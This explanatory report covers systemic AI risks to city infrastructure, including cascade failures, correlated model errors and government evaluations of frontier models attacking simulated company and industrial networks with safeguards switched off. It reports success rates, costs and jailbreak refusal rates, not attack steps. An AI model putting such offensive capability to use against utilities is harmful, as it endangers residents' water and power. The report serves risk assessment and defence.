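# Systemic risks from advanced AI to cities, infrastructure and society, and the proposed governance responses

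## What is a systemic risk, and where is AI used in a city?

A systemic risk from advanced AI is the risk that AI could start or worsen a failure that spreads from one of a society's services or institutions to others. Cities are especially vulnerable to such failures because their power, water, transport, communications and public offices depend on one another. A recent blackout that did not involve AI shows how these failures spread.

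On 28 April 2025 the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. The blackout affected 60 million people and lasted between six and 24 hours, according to *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). All trains and metros stopped. Traffic lights went out, which caused accidents and put pressure on the police, and payment systems went down. Water utilities, whose pumps need electricity, reported interrupted supply and lost pressure, and the speed of their recovery depended on their backup systems, according to Bluefield Research's *Spain's Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025).

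The mobile network failed more slowly. In Portugal, fewer than 0.1% of users had no service before the blackout. Two hours into it, the share was over 10%, and late that day it passed 60% in the worst-affected areas as batteries and generators at the masts ran down. These figures come from *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, a study by the mobile operators' trade body, GSMA. The study also found large differences between operators. At DIGI, up to 90% of subscribers had no coverage for more than a day.

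Power, water, transport, communications and health care are critical infrastructure, meaning services whose loss would seriously harm a society. That day they failed in a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one causes the next. Services can also fail together without a chain, because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Systemic risk is the risk that harm spreads through connected systems or strikes many of them at once.

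The batteries at the masts were a fallback, a way to keep a service running when its normal system fails. For automated systems, the fallback is often a person doing the work by hand. Resilience is the broader ability to keep working under stress and recover quickly, and DIGI's network was evidently less resilient than its rivals' networks.

Operational technology is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. At a waterworks, it includes programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps, so a software fault can cut off the water supply.

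The causes of the blackout were electrical. A panel of 49 experts blamed many interacting factors, including grid oscillations and gaps in voltage control, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. When it published the final report, ENTSO-E (2026) stressed that local developments can have system-wide effects. The masts and pumps would still have needed electricity if an AI program had caused the first fault.

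### The legal definition

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, defines "systemic risk" more narrowly. The definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers only risks from general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. The risk must be specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And the harm must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. Lawmakers have since amended other parts of the article but not this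 definition, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* confirms.

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks from general-purpose models. If a grid company used a small program built only to forecast demand, and a bad forecast blacked out a region, the blackout would fall outside that definition, even though the people living there would call it systemic. The Act deals with AI in infrastructure under other headings, which carry their own duties.

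The definition also changes as the technology advances. Taken literally, it could exclude a model merely because newer models have overtaken it, even though the older model would be no less able to help an attacker. In practice, regulators start from a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once this passes a threshold, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding tests of what models can do.

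The legal sense is wider in one respect, because it does not require a chain of breakdowns. A slow erosion of fundamental rights across the EU could therefore qualify.

### Two ways of sorting the risks

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) started from the Act's definition in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and set out to catalogue what academics have written about these risks. They searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract and settled disagreements by discussion. That left 112 documents to check closely, of which they kept 86. They read these quickly and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk.

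The categories concerning politics and rights are democracy, discrimination, fundamental rights, governance, and the concentration of power. Others are economic disruption, environmental damage, the corruption of information, security, and warfare. "Control" covers AI systems that act against human interests, and "irreversible change" covers lasting damage to social structures and relationships. The last category, harm to non-humans, covers animals and any future AI that can suffer.

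The taxonomy has no separate category for infrastructure, although it starts from Recital 110 of the Act, whose examples include disruption of critical sectors and a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". Infrastructure appears mostly among the taxonomy's 50 sources of risk. These include heavy reliance on AI in critical sectors, dependence on a few providers, the dominance of a few models ("algorithmic monoculture") and networks so interconnected that a problem in one part spreads to others.

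Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not judge whether any of the risks is plausible, that they listed the categories alphabetically rather than by severity, and that many of the 86 documents they drew on had not been peer reviewed. A risk's inclusion therefore shows only that scholars have discussed it. Uuk and colleagues also observe that most systemic risks in this literature build up gradually, as climate change does, and that few are sudden events like the Iberian blackout.

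The US Department of Homeland Security divided the subject in a way that is more use to someone who runs a waterworks. Its guidelines of April 2024 grew out of risk assessments by the agencies responsible for the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, as described in Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The department's cybersecurity agency compared these assessments and arrived at three types of risk, which ClearanceJobs, a news site for people in security work, sets out at length:

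- Attacks using AI, where someone uses it to plan, improve or scale up a physical or cyber attack. An intruder might have a model write the code for breaking into a pumping station.
- Attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure. Someone could feed false sensor readings to a program that forecasts demand.
- Failures in the design or use of AI, with no attacker at all. A model whose training data came from mild winters may misjudge a hard one.

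The division between attacks and malfunctions is clear, but it omits harms from technology that works as its owners intended. A data centre can draw heavily on a city's electricity, and software can replace a large part of the city's office workers, without any attack or malfunction. The taxonomy can place these harms under environment and economy.

### Where cities use AI

How much damage a faulty AI system can do depends a good deal on whether it advises a person or acts by itself. *The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities* (Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues, 2023), a commentary by urban researchers, contrasts urban dashboards with "city brains". A dashboard collects data about a city and shows them to officials, who decide what to do. A city brain is a large AI platform that draws on cameras across a city and can manage traffic without waiting for a human decision. The commentary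 also distinguishes city brains from ordinary automation, such as an automated metro train, which makes no choices because it can only follow its track. The newest systems that act by themselves are AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

Most documented uses of AI in electric power are advisory. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that more utilities now use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is moving to AI-driven forecasting with Google, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Staff normally use forecasts and outage models to help them decide what to switch and where to send crews. A customer-service program may answer callers by itself, but it does not control the grid. Software that adjusts the grid directly is not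 advisory, and "system optimisation and control" was already among the energy uses covered in *AI & Cities*, a 2022 guide for local authorities by Koseki, Jameson and colleagues, published by the UN's housing agency and the Canadian institute Mila.

It is hard to say how many utilities have gone that far. Regulators don't seem to know either, since New York's Public Service Commission moved in September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI use twice a year. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the rule as one of the first of its kind in the United States. The commission's reason was that growing dependence on AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure, as Walton reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026).

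Even less public information is available on AI in water systems. Koseki and colleagues include water and waste among the fields where cities can apply AI, but current counts of the utilities that do so are hard to find. Advising and acting are at least easy to tell apart here. A program that identifies a likely leak leaves the digging to a crew, whereas one that sets pump speeds or chemical doses directly controls the operational technology.

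AI acts on its own most visibly in traffic. City brains are emerging mainly in China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, and Cugurullo and colleagues describe them as setting traffic strategies independently of humans. However, their paper is a general commentary and does not measure how often staff intervene. The evidence on self-driving taxis is firmer because one fleet has been through a blackout.

In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, where Waymo runs hundreds of driverless cars, Fortune (2025) reported. The cars' software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that although the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to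 the congestion on already jammed streets. Videos showed a few of them stopped in the middle of junctions. Waymo then suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over.

Each car could normally fall back on human help, but in the blackout they all needed the same help at once, a small example of a common-cause failure. Waymo blames most of the gridlock on the outage and the dead signals. It has an interest in doing so, but the claim is plausible given how much of the city was dark. Its remedy is to give the cars more information about outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively", which presumably means fewer requests for human help. That may well be right for a junction, but it removes a human check because the people doing the checking could not keep up, and other operators will face the same choice.

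In emergency response and policing, AI sometimes informs human decisions and sometimes makes the decisions itself. Police departments have used Palantir software to predict crimes, with officers interpreting the predictions before acting on them. Some contact-tracing apps determined who had to isolate at home. Cugurullo and colleagues cite both examples, but neither shows how many ambulance or fire services use AI today.

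*AI & Cities* groups the uses of AI in city administration under internal efficiency, dealing with the public and informing policy. Much of this AI is officially advisory. Whether it stays advisory in practice depends on rules about who checks its output, and those rules lag even in a city as large and well staffed as New York. McDonough reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how its government should use AI when the state comptroller audited it.

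### Dependence in both directions

AI also depends on infrastructure. Models run in data centres, which need power and water, and their answers travel over telecommunications networks. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on making infrastructure resilient, that AI and infrastructure therefore depend on each other. For example, a utility might plan its repairs with a model in a distant data centre. It needs the plan most during a blackout, when the link to the data centre may be failing along with the phone masts. Backup generators lower that risk until their fuel runs out.

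The same paper compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle with. It predicts that AI will have a greater effect because it will gradually replace the workers who could have stepped in.

### Routes to harm

AI can contribute to harm in a city in several ways, and each calls for different evidence. Attackers can use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in operational technology. Researchers study this using records of real intrusions and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks safely. Developers, the companies that build the models, try to prevent such use with safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Safeguards are far weaker on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.

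AI can also cause harm without an attacker. An operator, meaning the utility, city or company that uses AI to provide a service, can put a model in charge of equipment, and the model may run it badly. The AI Act calls this party a "deployer" and uses "operator" more broadly. Data centres can strain the power and water supplies they share with residents. AI can disrupt jobs, public information and government offices even when every machine works as intended, and people may gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. How far any of these harms spreads depends on how the systems are connected.

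## How does one failure spread to other systems?

AI could make both cascades and common-cause failures worse, but the arithmetic is different for each.

### Cascades

Suppose each failure in a cascade causes m further failures on average. The first failure causes m more, those cause m², and so on, so the expected total is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1. Counting the first failure, the total is 2 at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 20 at m = 0.95, so a small loss of slack can double the expected total in a network that is already near its limit. When m is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and the cascade can spread through the whole network.

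If each failure causes an average of m further failures, and the number follows a Poisson distribution (the standard choice for counts of rare events), about 42% of cascades still die out at m = 1.5. At m = 0.9, about 41% of first failures cause no others, and the average of 10 failures per cascade comes from a minority of very large cascades. Seeing a few small faults end without spreading therefore gives an operator little evidence about whether the next one will spread.

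Physicists have a more detailed model for services that depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) describes two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Links within each network are random, and every node (a station or a computer) depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only while its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

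The cascade starts when some nodes in the first network fail at random. Their partners in the second network fail too, which disconnects other nodes in that network from its main cluster. Those nodes stop working, and so do their partners in the first network. Failures continue to spread back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

Two fully interdependent random networks collapse after fewer failures than a single one does, according to the review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010). A single random network with an average of k links per node collapses when the share of surviving nodes drops to 1/k, so with four links per node, 75% of the nodes must fail. For two networks that depend on each other completely, the threshold is 2.4554/k, so with four links per node, the pair collapses when about 39% of the nodes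 in one of them fail.

The pair also collapses much more suddenly. About 31% of the original nodes still work just before the threshold, according to the formulas of Buldyrev and colleagues, and practically none work just past it. A single network that had lost the same 39% would still have about 54% of its nodes working, and would decline smoothly with further losses.

Backup power makes the networks less dependent on each other, because a node with its own supply no longer needs its partner. The table shows the effect for sparser networks, with 2.5 links per node. The figures for complete dependence and no dependence follow from the formulas above. Havlin and colleagues simulated the other two cases close to the point of collapse.

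| Dependence between the two networks | Nodes lost in the first network at collapse | Type of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | about 2% | sudden |
| 70% of the first network's nodes and 60% of the second's | about 25% | sudden |
| 20% of the first network's nodes and 75% of the second's | about 40% | gradual |
| None | 60% | gradual |

This independence lasts only as long as the batteries do. During the blackout in Portugal, phone masts went from being fairly independent of the grid to almost wholly dependent on it, so a long outage can move a city higher in the table.

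Real power grids do not behave like the random networks in Buldyrev and colleagues' model, which used random links and one-to-one partners for simplicity. Engineers plan a grid's links, and when a line fails, its current spreads across all the remaining lines according to physical laws, so the next line to overload may be far away. The model also leaves out voltage, which can cause a power station to shut down while it is still well connected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, explains that generators in Spain disconnected because the voltage was too high.

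The model's best-known illustration, Italy's national blackout of 2003, is also weaker than it looks. Havlin and colleagues attribute the blackout to the coupling between the power grid and its communication network, and they map a cascade spreading across the country. They produced the map by running the model on Italian data, with every server assigned to the nearest power station, rather than by reconstructing the actual blackout.

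Engineers who want numbers for a particular grid simulate that grid instead. One such study, in the journal *Joule*, examined billions of possible triggering events on the European grid. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) reports that the study found blackouts could become more likely as Europe approaches zero emissions, unless governments and grid companies spend another €1.1 to €2.5 billion a year on stability and transmission. The 39% figure is therefore not a forecast for any city. The more credible finding is that mutual dependence reduces how much damage a system can take, and that independent backup increases it again.

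### Failures with a common cause

Suppose ten utilities each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten have one in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose that a tenth of each utility's risk comes from one AI supplier that they all use. The supplier fails in one year out of a thousand and causes all ten utilities to fail, which raises the yearly chance of a total failure to about one in a thousand. The average number of failures across the group is still 0.1 a year. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of each system's risk that has a common cause.

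The shared supplier makes a year with no failures slightly more likely. At least one utility fails in 9.6% of years if the risks are independent, and in about 8.7% if the utilities share the supplier. No utility would notice the danger from its own records, since its own risk is 1% in both cases, so someone has to look at all ten together. New York's new reporting rule could allow its regulator to do that if the utilities' reports name their suppliers.

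The example assumes that each utility's risk stays at 1%, which is unfair to the supplier because a good AI system might prevent many of the failures that utilities now have separately. Residents would see fewer failures overall but still face the one-in-a-thousand year of simultaneous failures. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse ten simultaneous failures are than ten separate ones. For water and power they are probably much worse, because utilities lend each other crews and equipment in an emergency and couldn't if all of them were in trouble.

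AI could create common causes of failure at several levels, including the model itself. Pendleton and colleagues observe that hundreds of billions of dollars in expected private investment are concentrated in a handful of AI companies. Figures for which models utilities use are hard to find, so nobody can reliably estimate beta, the share of failures that come from a common cause.

Better figures exist for the cloud computing companies that host many of the models. The consultancy Synergy estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market and 48% of the data-centre capacity that such services need, as reported by the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah in *الأعطال التقنية تكشف هشاشة اعتماد العالم على شركات الحوسبة السحابية* (2026). Two utilities with different AI suppliers may therefore still depend on the same host.

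A physical fault at a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the main power feed to one of Google's data centres in London. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the outage disrupted services for about six hours and affected banks, courts and hospitals. Google partly blamed a misconfigured programmable logic controller, which did not check both for low voltage and for the physical position of a breaker. The data centre was one of three zones in Google's London region, and Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) advised customers to move their work elsewhere if they could. Data centre failures can also affect the power grid, which has to cope when large data centres suddenly stop drawing power.

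Updates are another common cause. When utilities use a model over the internet, its developer can update it for every customer on the same day. A flaw in the new version then reaches all of them at once, and customers who tested the old version may not know the model has changed.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Even utilities with different suppliers and hosts would share a risk if their models tended to be wrong about the same things. Researchers have tested models on questions with known answers and found a large overlap in their errors.

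The newest experiment, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), tested models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means proportional. By the usual formula, n answers whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. Thirty answers from different models are therefore equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise the total above 1/r, or about 1.7. Errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than across families, so changing vendors may bring less independence than a buyer would expect. It still brings some, since repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91.

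As a rough illustration, suppose two utilities use different models, each of which makes a dangerous mistake on 1% of days. If the mistakes are independent, both happen on the same day about once in 27 years, but with a correlation of 0.59 they coincide about twice a year. The real rate could be far lower, because the correlation comes from small models answering estimation puzzles, and nobody has run the equivalent test on models that operate pumps.

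Shared errors also weaken the common idea of asking several models and taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered legal questions wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, whereas the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so on some questions the vote rejected a correct answer. Part of the overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead people too.

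Whether two models are wrong in the same way matters for safety. If one forecasts far too little demand for water and the other far too much, the disagreement warns the staff, but if both forecast too little, the staff get no such warning. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately how often two models are both wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

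The format of a test can create patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. This is a reason to be careful with multiple-choice results such as the Colombian ones, but it doesn't apply to the Fermi questions, where the models had to produce a number.

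Larger models also make similar errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions that remained after removing those whose answers might have leaked into the training data.

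The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison is less reliable than the rest because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions. When something very unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so a set of questions with many surprises would raise the correlation among people too. GPT-4o is also an old model. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are not necessarily independent.

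### Three precedents

The following three failures show how a fault spreads through the kinds of connection that AI systems also have, although AI caused none of them.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The crashes still grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, because so many large organisations used CrowdStrike's software. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time.

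This was almost purely a common-cause failure, because the computers all received the same bad file and did not bring each other down. It is good evidence that one supplier's mistake can interrupt essential services in many countries within hours, but weaker evidence of how long an AI failure would last. A developer that runs a model in its own data centres could restore the previous version without sending anyone to customers' machines. But a model that has started to give slightly wrong answers may go unnoticed for weeks, whereas a crashed computer is hard to overlook.

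The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 combined a common cause with a cascade. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a flawed change that engineers began rolling out gradually in July to the servers that route traffic to the company's online services. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the flaw partly because they had tended to use weaker machines, and the flaw was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

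An automatic backup system then moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same servers when nearly 14% of their capacity was already out of service. Some servers stopped responding under the extra load. Microsoft's systems sent their users to healthy servers, as they normally do, and this overloaded those servers too.

In the simple cascade formula, m rose as the failure went on. With 14% of the servers missing, each of the others carries about 16% more traffic. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, and if all the traffic had kept coming, the rest would have faced at least five times their normal load. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but a separate fault prevented this. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back.

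During the Microsoft outage, users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within an hour, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). British police could not receive crime reports online, and a judge in Manchester sent a jury home. In Austin, city employees could not send or receive email. The outage also affected an AI supplier, Anthropic, which reported trouble with some Claude services, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026).

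Most essential services kept running during the outage. Baltimore told residents that city services were operating normally apart from delayed email, and a Toronto hospital network reported no effect on patient care. People could still make phone calls. The outage is strong evidence that gradual updates and automatic backups can fail together, but it provides little evidence that a cloud failure would stop a city's water or power. That would depend on how many utilities needed the cloud for moment-to-moment control. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of the outage.

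The Iberian blackout spread much faster. At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada, according to ENTSO-E. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and within a second 928 more across five provinces, for a total of about 2,000 megawatts. Spain then lost its entire load of 25,638 megawatts and Portugal its entire 5,900, and restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, the trade site Digital Substation reports.

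The failure spread from one generator to the next through rising voltage. The generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection let it rise until others disconnected to protect themselves. The grid automatically cut off some customers, a defence that works when power is short but also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Twenty-four seconds after the first loss, the lines to France and Morocco disconnected, and the rest of Europe had no disturbance.

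This cascade also involved a common cause. Many of Spain's renewable generators ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage, so none of these helped to stabilise it. Many also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs, though no single generator's settings would have mattered much.

The losses from the 2025 blackout spread beyond the power companies. The oil company Repsol is suing Spanish power firms for €120 million over the outage, according to Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026).

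The blackout shows that a local fault can take down two countries before anyone can react. Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but operators switched them by hand. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected when the collapse began, and there was no time to connect the rest. This complicates the idea that human control is the safe option, though it isn't evidence that AI would have run the grid better or worse.

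## How well can AI models attack infrastructure in tests?

The best AI models can now break into a well-protected test network without human help, at least when their safeguards are off and nobody is defending the network. The evidence that they could damage a power station or a waterworks is weaker, because the most demanding test so far did not go beyond the office computers.

The simplest tests of hacking skill are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests models on these puzzles at several levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

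A real attack strings together dozens of such steps across many machines, and a cyber range tests whether a model can do that. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that puzzles are also unrealistic in other ways and represent defenders' monitoring poorly. One AISI range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

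Long attacks are hard because small error rates compound. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time would complete the attack 27% of the time, while at 99% it would complete it 72% of the time. Models can often retry a failed step, so their actual completion rates should be higher than this calculation suggests. But the calculation helps explain why a somewhat better model can go from rarely finishing a range to usually finishing it.

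### Why a plant is harder to attack than an office

An intruder who controls a utility's office network, which holds email, documents and accounts, can steal data or lock out the staff. The utility might then shut down equipment as a precaution. To cause physical damage, the intruder also has to get from the office computers into the operational technology, which well-run plants keep separate, and then make the machinery do something harmful. Stopping a pump for an hour may harm nobody if the storage tanks are full, and some safety devices are mechanical and cannot be controlled over a network.

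Few attackers reach the industrial machinery itself. Those who do differ in whether they understand it well enough to break it, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Researchers at the security company Kaspersky told the site that many recent attempts on industrial systems looked "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

AI might supply the knowledge that attackers lack. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argued that machine-learning models of an industrial process could help advanced attackers fail less often but would do little for unskilled ones. That analysis predates today's general-purpose models, which can explain an engineering manual to a beginner, so its conclusion about unskilled attackers now looks doubtful.

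### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, not an energy company as its name suggests. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI did not plant an attack route in this network, although its earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find.

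The network had separate areas for general business, management and research. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, special workstations for administrators and automatic security software on the machines. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research area and gave them no further guidance.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, though the model could still fail sometimes.

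The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

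AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker might get some requests through, but a long attack needs many answers, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

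Safeguards on the leading models help only while attackers have no good alternative. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber ability. Its earlier estimate was six to ten months.

Zero Energy also had no person or AI system watching for intruders or responding to them, only security software that ran automatically. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed in a company with a security team on duty. A small water utility may have nobody watching overnight, so the lack of defenders is more realistic for that kind of target.

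*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Nobody knows how many of the 23 successful runs would have succeeded without this mistake.

Finally, Zero Energy was a company network, not a plant. It was small, and it used no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. It also had no real users or forgotten old machines. That probably made the test harder than a real attack, since careless users and old equipment give intruders easy openings. Other differences made it easier. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The models also had only one narrow goal, which they could reach without touching a pump or a switch.

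Zorz notes that the models could score higher with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may matter more to a utility than what the models can do alone.

A separate evaluation suggests that the jump from no successes to a perfect score exaggerates the models' progress. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class. A similar improvement probably produced the perfect score in Zero Energy because a model there either completes the whole chain or fails.

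### Tests on industrial systems

AISI has a separate range called Cooling Tower, which simulates the industrial control technology that power plants and factories use, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026. The model got stuck on the ordinary computers in the range, so the test showed little about how well it can attack machinery.

In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. It also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes both results. The research group Epoch AI explains that these results differ from the earlier ones partly because there were two Mythos Previews, an early internal version and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to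 selected organisations.

The Cooling Tower result appears to be the latest that AISI has published for that range, and it predates both Astra models. It also comes from only ten attempts, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Those successes were still the first demonstration that a model can complete a simulated industrial attack from beginning to end.

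*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI system ranked among the top ten of more than 1,000 teams in a 48-hour contest of industrial puzzles, run in 2025 by the industrial security company Dragos. The paper is mainly about skills such as analysing malicious software and tracing an intruder's actions, which are at least as useful to defenders as to attackers. A contest of this kind gives little idea of whether the system could damage a working plant.

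The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to re-enact attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Its researchers wanted to help defenders find where their protections fail, fix them, and repeat the attack to see whether the fix works. The laboratory built software that turned plain-language instructions into chains of actions and gave Claude ready-made tools for some of them.

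The laboratory estimated that Claude cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When one of the ready-made tools failed during a run, Claude switched to another known technique. The work dates from summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic has since released several more capable models.

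The laboratory estimated the time saved and did not test Claude directly against human experts. The researchers also did part of the work in advance when they built the tools. Anthropic, which sells Claude, describes how quickly the model re-enacted the attacks but not how they would have affected the water. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up skilled people who already have a realistic copy of a plant, but weaker evidence about outsiders, who would first have to learn how the plant works.

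The security company Frenos tested the planning stage on a much larger scale. It gave ten AI models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan the steps to a specific objective. Its nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%.

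The gap between the frontier models is surprisingly large. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had about 250, far too many for luck to explain the gap. Some models may have refused to help, in which case their low scores would reflect their safeguards more than their ability. Outsiders cannot check this because Frenos did not name the models. The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded 36.2% of the time, more often than those three frontier models, while the strongest American open-weight model succeeded 5.2% of the time.

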